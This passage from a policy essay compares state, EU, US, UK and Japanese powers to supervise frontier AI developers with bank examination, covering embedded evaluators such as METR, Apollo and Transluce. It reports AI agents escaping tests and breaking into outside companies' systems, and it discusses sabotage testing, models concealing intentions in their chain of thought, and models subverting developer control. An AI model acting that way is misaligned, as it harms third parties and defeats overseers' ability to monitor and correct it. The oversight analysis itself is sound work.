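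A California official might still persuade a developer to put a promise in its framework, and the attorney general could then enforce it, as in New York. But if a developer declined a request to send its test results in a common format, the official could not credibly threaten to write a rule, because the legislature would first have to change the law.

SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, which the final RAISE Act lacks. An employee who knows that a summary left out an alarming test result may be more useful to the state than another summary. New York's attorney general is seeking similar information through a general portal, and in September 2026 urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices there, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Officials can learn from such tips about problems that an employee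 already finds worrying, but tips are less help with problems that nobody inside the company has noticed, which a good examiner looks for.

California may get closer to supervision by another route. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits for AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). How close the state gets will depend largely on whether auditors can demand documents and whether the state sees their findings.

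### Whether federal law overrides the states

A developer has less reason to accommodate a state official if Congress may soon cancel the official's powers. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not enacted a law preempting state regulation of frontier AI. According to StateScoop, the main proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft, and its drafters planned to collect comments before formally introducing it and splitting it into several bills.

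An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. President Trump's order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with federal policy, as Spangler explains, and the task force would have to persuade a court. StateScoop also describes the order as "banning states from enforcing" their AI laws, which overstates its legal effect.

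New York and California can therefore use their laws for now, and Illinois plans to follow in 2027 with SB 315. The dispute may still make state officials more cautious. A published reporting duty is relatively easy to defend in court, but an official who pressed a developer for a two-month delay without a clear basis in the statute might give the task force an attractive test case.

### The European Union

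The European Commission has much stronger powers than either state. Its AI Office oversees developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later.

Article 91 of the act allows the Commission to request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts for this and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

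The act calls all of these "requests", but they are not informal requests in the banking sense, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. In New York, the same developer would face at most $1 million for a first violation.

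#### Dialogue and the code of practice

These powers give weight to less formal contacts. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it asks for access to a model or for a safety measure. If the developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. An American bank regulator does something similar when it accepts a written commitment from a bank's board. The Commission gets a promise tailored to one developer without writing a rule for all of them, and the developer avoids a contested case.

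The Commission also relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. Developers that sign can rely on the code to show that they meet their legal duties. Those that do not sign must show this another way, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that they may receive more requests for information. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the commitments a developer made under the code.

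The code therefore resembles the American guidelines on banks' internal controls. A developer may refuse to follow the code, but it will then face extra work and closer attention.

#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first public test of these powers came from the summer's hacking incidents. Besides OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed this in October 2026. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

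By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could open formal proceedings that month, although the decision might slip into January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

This sequence looks much like bank supervision. Officials first accepted what the companies volunteered, then asked for more, and only then considered a formal case. But the AI Office reacted to incidents that had already harmed outsiders, whereas a bank examiner tries to find weaknesses before they cause harm. An examiner who had reviewed the companies' test environments in the spring might have asked them to fix the flaws.

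Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such tests. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably becomes a real-world test when an agent breaks into another company's systems.

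The companies replied anyway, which is evidence that a request can succeed even when its legal basis is doubtful. They may have feared the fine for refusing, or thought that silence after such an embarrassing incident would look worse than any answer. In a case with no publicized incident, only the fear of a fine would apply.

The AI Office would have the best chance of any authority of getting a common format for test results, since it can demand the results themselves. The two-month delay would be harder to get, because the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and inconclusive tests may not meet that standard. If the developer planned to use the model only inside its own offices in California, it could also argue that the model was not on the European market. The Commission's position would be much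 better if the developer were already selling the model in Europe.

### The American and British testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have technical staff who test frontier models, but neither has legal power to demand a model, order a change or fine a developer. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that does not regulate companies. The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Both started in 2023 as AI safety institutes and took their current names in 2025.

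AI authorities get access to models by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their release. It would test the models and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Some developers have since voluntarily agreed to admit embedded evaluators from private organizations.

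Developers sometimes act on what the institutes tell them. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. No law required it to, but a company has good reason to fix a flaw that would embarrass it and is easy to fix. OpenAI also chose to publish this example, and outsiders don't know how many suggestions developers have declined.

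The two-month delay would be a much harder test of such an agreement. The developer would lose time to its competitors over a danger its own staff might doubt, and the institute could only try to persuade it. If the institute pressed too hard, the developer might share less next time or let the agreement lapse. A bank examiner doesn't have this worry, because a bank can't end its examinations by refusing to cooperate.

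The institutes can offer developers something in return. Government testers may know more than a developer about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers, and a favorable test result can reassure customers. A developer may also cooperate because it hopes to sell to the government or to avoid stricter laws. StateScoop reports that the draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. The money could pay for more and better tests, but it would not oblige a developer to submit a model.

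Japan also relies mainly on persuasion, but it has put this approach into a statute. Its 2025 AI law allows the government to investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and to respond with guidance and advice. The law requires businesses to cooperate but sets no fines. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through "administrative guidance" of this kind, and the Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to punish a company for declining to follow it. A company that needs a ministry's licenses or subsidies may still find it hard to refuse, but a foreign AI developer usually needs much less from the ministry.

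### Ranking the authorities

The table ranks the authorities by what a large developer could lose under the law if it refused an informal request. A ranking by expertise would look quite different, because the American and British institutes were testing frontier models years before DIGIT hired its first full-time employee.

| Rank | Authority | What it may demand to see | What it may order | What it may fine | What it does informally |
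|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | European Commission (AI Office) | Documents, other information and access to models | Compliance, reduction of systemic risks, and restriction or recall of a model | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Structured dialogue, guidelines and a voluntary code of practice |
| 2 | New York (DIGIT and the attorney general) | Incident reports, risk summaries and disclosure statements, with more possible by rule | No express power over models or safeguards | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, through the attorney general; $1,000 a day by DIGIT over disclosure statements | Inquiries to a named contact, agreed reporting schedules and suggestions for frameworks |
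| 3 | California (Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general) | Incident reports and risk summaries | No express power over models or safeguards | Up to $1 million per violation, through the attorney general | No dedicated supervisor; officials can suggest changes to frameworks |
| 4 | Japan | Cooperation with government inquiries, without a penalty for refusal | Nothing | Nothing | Guidance and advice under the 2025 law |
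| 5 (tied) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Only what developers agree to share | Nothing | Nothing | Tests models and suggests improvements |
| 5 (tied) | UK AI Security Institute | Only what developers agree to share | Nothing | Nothing | Tests models and suggests improvements |

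## Getting inside information from a developer

The American and British testing institutes see only what developers agree to show them. Examiners at the largest US banks depend much less on goodwill, because they have a legal right to inspect the banks and they work on site all year.

### How a resident team works

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), by Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the Federal Reserve kept a team of 15 to 20 people at each of the largest banking groups. Each team spent much of its time reading internal reports that the bank already prepared for its managers. It also met regularly with risk managers, internal auditors and the heads of the main businesses. Between meetings it asked questions whenever something looked odd, and it set aside time for in-depth reviews of single subjects, which could take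 several specialists weeks.

Suppose a bank's weekly report shows that one trading desk has exceeded its risk limit three times in a month, which the bank's published accounts would not reveal. An examiner raises this at the next meeting, and the risk managers reply that the limit is out of date. To check, the examiner asks for the emails in which the desk requested a higher limit. If nobody can find any, the examiners may spend a month reviewing how limits are set and enforced across the bank.

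The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses far fewer people. It posts at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant in the United States. Its rules require the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and forbid staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived. Two people can cover a plant partly because they can see much of what they check, such as whether a valve is open or a backup generator starts. Most of an AI developer's risks are in software and records, so a team there would probably need to be more like the one at a bank.

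### What an AI team would ask for

Take the developer that wants to use a new model to help build its successor, although its tests for sabotage are inconclusive. A resident team would want to see:

- the results of every sabotage test, including runs that the developer repeated or dropped;
- incident records, in case the model has already misbehaved in ordinary use inside the company;
- the model itself, including versions saved earlier in training and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers;
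- the engineers who ran the tests, without their managers in the room;
- the record of the decision to use the model internally, including who approved it, on what evidence, and who objected.

The team would also need to see these things early. Outside testers have often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A tester also can't learn from a finished model whether the company monitors every internal use, or what its staff do when they notice something alarming.

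### METR at Anthropic

Since the summer of 2026, two developers have given outsiders access that partly resembles a bank examiner's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions, along with whatever evidence they could share.

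Six METR employees have equipment and workspace from Anthropic and can use its internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two organizations defined in advance, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Its other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

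METR's first project under deep access had begun two months before the announcement. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team was small compared with the Federal Reserve's, but it had only one main question to answer. The project was closer to a single deep review than to year-round supervision.

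### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate subject:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect it, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
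- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Within that run, it can set its own priorities.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

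In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to what he promised. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and a large number of transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing. Unlike a bank, which cannot turn away an examiner it dislikes, OpenAI also had to approve the individual staff members, and could screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

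Access to employees is even more limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

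Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions informally that colleagues reran a sabotage test until the model passed. A bank examiner who heard something similar could ask for the records immediately. Apollo might need OpenAI's permission to see them, and without the records or the company's confirmation it could not publish the engineer's claim. It could, however, report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

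OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before they become public. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model is unfit for internal work, because the developer could keep using the model in the meantime.

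Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that matters for the model intended to build its own successor. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise, and both judgments seem fair.

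### What private evidence has added

METR's earlier work with Anthropic gives some idea of how useful such access is. The most instructive example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe, partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But a model penalized in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to act on them without writing them down.

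METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider might have suspected the problem but would have had little chance of getting an answer. Anthropic apparently did not know the right answer until METR pressed it, so good questions can also produce information that isn't in a developer's existing records.

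METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. The private evidence corrected part of the argument, but METR still agreed that the risk was low.

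The August 2026 risk report is a less comfortable example. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been accurate, but it left out most of the uncertainty.

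That doubt affected a safety judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this view in November, but a resident examiner could have raised it in July.

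METR has also examined several developers in one exercise, much as bank agencies examine several banks in a horizontal review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer. After the developers approved what it could disclose, METR wrote a public report on all of them. An authority could use the same procedure to compare developers' practices before asking any of them to change.

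### What an evaluator lacks

Banks are legally required to admit their examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, whatever one thinks of METR's independence. Throwing METR out would cause Anthropic some embarrassment, especially after it compared METR's staff to bank examiners. But few people would notice if Anthropic answered questions more slowly or approved fewer requests. OpenAI would not have to act to end the pilots, since they expire by themselves.

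The law also helps bank examiners get honest and complete answers. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime. Another statute lets a bank give examiners legally privileged documents, such as its lawyers' advice about an incident, without losing the privilege against anyone else. A developer that showed METR the same kind of advice might later have to hand it to someone suing the company, so its lawyers have good reason to withhold some of the most useful documents.

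Hill pointed out that an evaluator also cannot require a company to correct anything. If METR concluded that Anthropic should wait two months before using a model to build its successor, it could only tell the company and publish its opinion, perhaps without the best evidence.

METR also has no public mandate. No legislature has told it how much risk to accept, and voters cannot hold anyone responsible for the questions it chooses. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it was auditing anything or providing meaningful oversight.

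The evaluators can still be useful to a government despite these gaps. They started work inside companies while New York's AI office was still hiring, and they already know how to question a developer. A legislature could authorize them to act for a public agency, which would choose the questions and receive the full answers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

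### Candor and public accountability

The law firmly protects the confidentiality that lets bank managers be frank with examiners. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, specifically exempts bank examination reports. AI developers worry about competitors, hackers and lawsuits rather than runs by depositors. Unless Congress created a similar exemption for AI, a federal AI authority might have to rely on the Act's general protection for trade secrets, which would not obviously cover an embarrassing safety decision.

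Confidentiality can keep readers from checking an assessor's conclusions. In METR's first deep assessment, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable aim, particularly to people who think AI is already advancing too quickly. But it can be hard to give evidence that a technique speeds up research without describing the technique, so this reason could justify redacting much of what a skeptical reader would want to check.

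Greater access seems to have brought heavier redaction, and a right to publish is less useful when the most important evidence is also the most sensitive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review under the older terms, but it removed nothing. The METR team inside the company could publish without a veto, but it had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to protect.

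METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where information is missing, though not what that information is.

The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could not get the missing information either. It wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, and the company's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

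The public cannot read a bank examination report, but a public agency wrote it, keeps it and can act on it, which makes the secrecy tolerable. The developers have similar confidentiality without such an agency. Anthropic would not give the full evidence for the acceleration study even to a committee of elected representatives, and Transluce's complete findings will go to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation.

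Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Without settled methods, readers cannot tell what an evaluator's private opinion is based on, and researchers will find it harder to develop those methods if they cannot see the evidence.

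Cotra's argument is more persuasive for some kinds of information than for others. A developer can often describe how it tested for sabotage, and how often the model failed, without revealing how it trained the model. An authority could informally ask the developer to publish those results, and could read the more sensitive material in private. It could also ask evaluators for their unredacted reports, though the evaluators would need the developer's consent or a law that overrode their confidentiality agreements.

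Each additional reader of a developer's inside information gives hackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterward.

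Public agencies are vulnerable to security breaches too. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed its emails, which contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then limited the information they shared electronically with the agency. A breach can therefore lead firms to share less, even with an agency that has a legal right to the information.

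Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this danger by supplying computers and workspace, so that evaluators can study much of the material without taking it away. But the evaluators then work on equipment owned by the company they are assessing. An authority could instead put its own secure machines in the developer's offices. Copying everything to a government database would give the authority's staff more independence but also put the secrets of every frontier developer in one place.

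## Writing an expectation that a developer can act on

An examiner who finds a weakness in a firm still has to explain what better practice would look like. American bank regulators have long done this for the models that banks use, and in April 2026 they replaced their main guidance on the subject.

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Most of these models are far simpler than a frontier AI system, but they raise a similar problem. Managers rely on results they cannot easily check, and the people who understand a model best are often those who built it and want the bank to use it.

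### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7, identifies two ways a model can do harm. The model may contain errors, or a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a bank might build a model from the records of salaried borrowers and then apply it to the self-employed.

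Suppose a bank develops a new model to decide who gets a credit card. Under the guidance, the bank should first add the model to an inventory of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry should give the model's purpose, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks.

Developers should write down what the model is for, and document its theory and data well enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand them. They should test it under a range of conditions, including extreme ones, to find out where it stops working.

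People who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval should then validate it. They should examine the design, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happens. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 5% did, the bank should find out why. Some validation should come before first use. A bank that finds serious defects should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits, until it has fixed them. Once a model is in use, the bank should review it at least once a year.

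The principle behind this was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has poor incentives, and one who cannot follow the statistics lacks competence. Even a competent validator with good incentives lacks influence if managers ignore their objections.

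The agencies wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Separate reporting lines could support it, but the agencies did not insist on a particular organizational structure. One sign of influence was a pattern of cases in which the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, as a result of validation.

### How it became a working standard, and paperwork

The guidance was not a rule, but examiners used it to assess banks. Its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), described it as intended for both banks and supervisors, and told all banks to make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations". A bank preparing for an examination therefore had good reason to check that it had something to show examiners for each part.

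The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, the OCC wrote a booklet on model risk for its examiners' handbook, and in 2021 the agencies explained how the guidance applied to systems for detecting money laundering. Banks and the companies that serve them came to rely heavily on it, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

Some readers also read requirements into the text that the agencies had not written. The annual review could just confirm that earlier validation was still good enough, which is much cheaper than validating a model again. Yet in 2025 the OCC had to clarify that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes this as correcting earlier misinterpretations. The OCC added that examiners would not criticize a bank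 solely for how often it validated models, provided that its approach suited its risks. The original text already allowed small banks to do less, but this evidently did not reassure them enough.

Large banks had a different complaint. In *Good Intentions — Bad Results*, Tahyar argues that supervision after the 2008 crisis came to focus on process and checklists. Banks kept minutes of management meetings that were almost transcripts, and supervisors insisted that they keep logs of "effective challenge". She believes this distracted banks and supervisors from serious financial risks, especially the rise in interest rates in 2022.

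Tahyar heads the financial institutions practice at the law firm Davis Polk, so her clients would benefit from lighter supervision. She acknowledges that her evidence about interest rates is anecdotal and invites the agencies to disprove it by publishing anonymous data on what examiners raised at the time. She also blames several other policies, so her argument does not show that the model guidance caused the problem.

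The logs are still a good example of how an expectation can go wrong. The agencies had asked for people with enough influence to change a model, but a log can show only that somebody objected. Influence is hard to inspect, whereas a bank can produce a log on request and an examiner can check it in an afternoon, so both sides could settle for the log without acting in bad faith.

### The replacement of April 2026

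On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC withdrew the 2011 text and issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

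The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they use many complex models or have unusual businesses. The 2011 guidance covered banks of every size, with instructions to adapt it. A numerical threshold is cruder, but a small bank can tell immediately whether it falls below it. Within a bank, the effort spent on a model should depend on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. For an unimportant model, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it important.

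The wording is also softer. In 2011 the agencies wrote that banks "should" do things, whereas the new text mostly describes what "sound practice" involves. It describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice". It drops the annual review and bases the timing of checks on the model. It keeps effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about a change.

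Validation should still generally come before first use, but a bank may start earlier for reasons such as an urgent business need. It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected and consider controls such as restricting the model's use. The 2011 guidance had a similar exception when a bank could not complete the checks, for example because it had too little data. Urgency is a much broader excuse, and an AI developer racing its competitors could probably claim it for every model.

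The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces material such as text and code, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers simpler forms of AI. Banks must work out suitable controls for generative and agentic AI from their general risk management. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to resolve many of the concerns themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said that the agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

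The agencies' reason is a good one for not prescribing technical tests, which would soon be out of date, but a weaker one for leaving out effective challenge. Critics who are competent, free to object and able to get something changed matter as much for a chatbot as for a credit score.

### Expectations formed through questions

Examiners did not wait for new guidance before raising the subject. In June 2026 three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in routine examinations, and one said that it came up in every examination. According to the Reuters story, The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, examiners asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. They wanted to know:

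- whether an AI tool could reach or infer data beyond what the bank had authorized;
- whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut a system down, and who had authority to intervene;
- whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards;
- how the bank would stop using a supplier after a safety breach.

U.S. bank regulators were not yet prescribing practices. Sources said AI was advancing much faster than regulators normally learn and write rules, so formal guidance could soon be obsolete. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, for example, planned to deploy agents later that year that could work for hours without human intervention.

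But an examiner can also create an expectation by asking a question, without writing anything down. A manager who hears an examiner ask about a kill switch can guess which answer the examiner would prefer, and will probably want a switch in place before the next visit. This is quick and takes little effort, and examiners can change their questions as they learn. It also leaves the bank to guess how fast the switch must work or whether it must stop every agent at once. Examiners may ask another bank a different question, and neither bank can easily appeal against what it was asked.

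Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked in a speech in May, "Have we established reasonable and effective supervisory expectations?" PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption* reports that she also asked whether bankers felt comfortable discussing new technologies with supervisors. Their comfort matters because a bank has less reason to be frank if it suspects its answers will count against it.

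By autumn, some regulators were putting their questions in writing. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that federal regulators were still adding questions, which now covered Chinese-developed technology, the use of agents in cyber defense and control of increasingly autonomous systems.

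On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners. It uses the term "super intelligence", from a recent executive order, for what most people call AI. The framework covers sixteen subjects, including permitted uses, human oversight, testing and recovery from failures. Its central idea is that controls should depend more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

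The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. It also says the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider, which is why a sensible bank will read it. Much of the advice describes what a bank "may" do. For example, a board may set a risk appetite for the technology (the amount of risk it will accept), but banks do not have to define a separate one. Those statements are consistent, but a compliance officer still can't tell whether an examiner will object if the bank has no separate risk appetite.

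An AI authority could reasonably begin with questions too, since its staff would have much to learn. Once they have asked several developers the same question and know which answer they want, they should write that answer down as an expectation.

### Prescribing a process or stating a result

The authority then has to choose whether to prescribe a process, such as having an independent person check a test, or to state a result, such as a maximum failure rate, and let the firm decide how to achieve it.

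An expectation can work well when it is based on results that people can measure soon enough. Suppose a bank's trading model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed the estimate two or three times. If they exceed it twelve times, the model is probably wrong, regardless of how many people approved it. The 2011 guidance called for this kind of comparison, known as back-testing. For models that make long-range forecasts, it also recommended early-warning measures, because the results could take years to arrive.

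A result is much harder to use when the concern is sabotage by an AI model. Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests and the model sabotages none of them. A model with a true sabotage rate of 1% would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tests cannot confidently rule out a rate slightly below 1%. At 1%, a model that performed 10,000 tasks a week inside the company would sabotage about 100 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which may be exactly what is in doubt.

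Stating a result also means choosing a number, which would bring back the problem of examiners deciding how much danger the public should accept. Developers could then aim for the number rather than for safety, as banks did with 364-day credit lines.

When an expectation specifies a process, the developer knows what to do and an examiner can check compliance before anything goes wrong. But the authority has to be right about which process works, and a developer can follow every step without becoming safer. The process may also stay in place after better methods appear, because a developer that has satisfied its examiners has little reason to try something new.

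For sabotage tests, the authority would probably do best to state the purpose of a check, describe one process it will accept, and let developers show that another works equally well. The EU's code of practice does something similar for developers' legal duties. Examiners need more judgment to apply this approach than to apply a checklist, and they may still favor the process the authority described because it is the easiest to recognize.

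### A hypothetical one-page expectation

The following text is hypothetical. It is about checking safety evaluations, the tests a developer uses to judge whether a model is dangerous.

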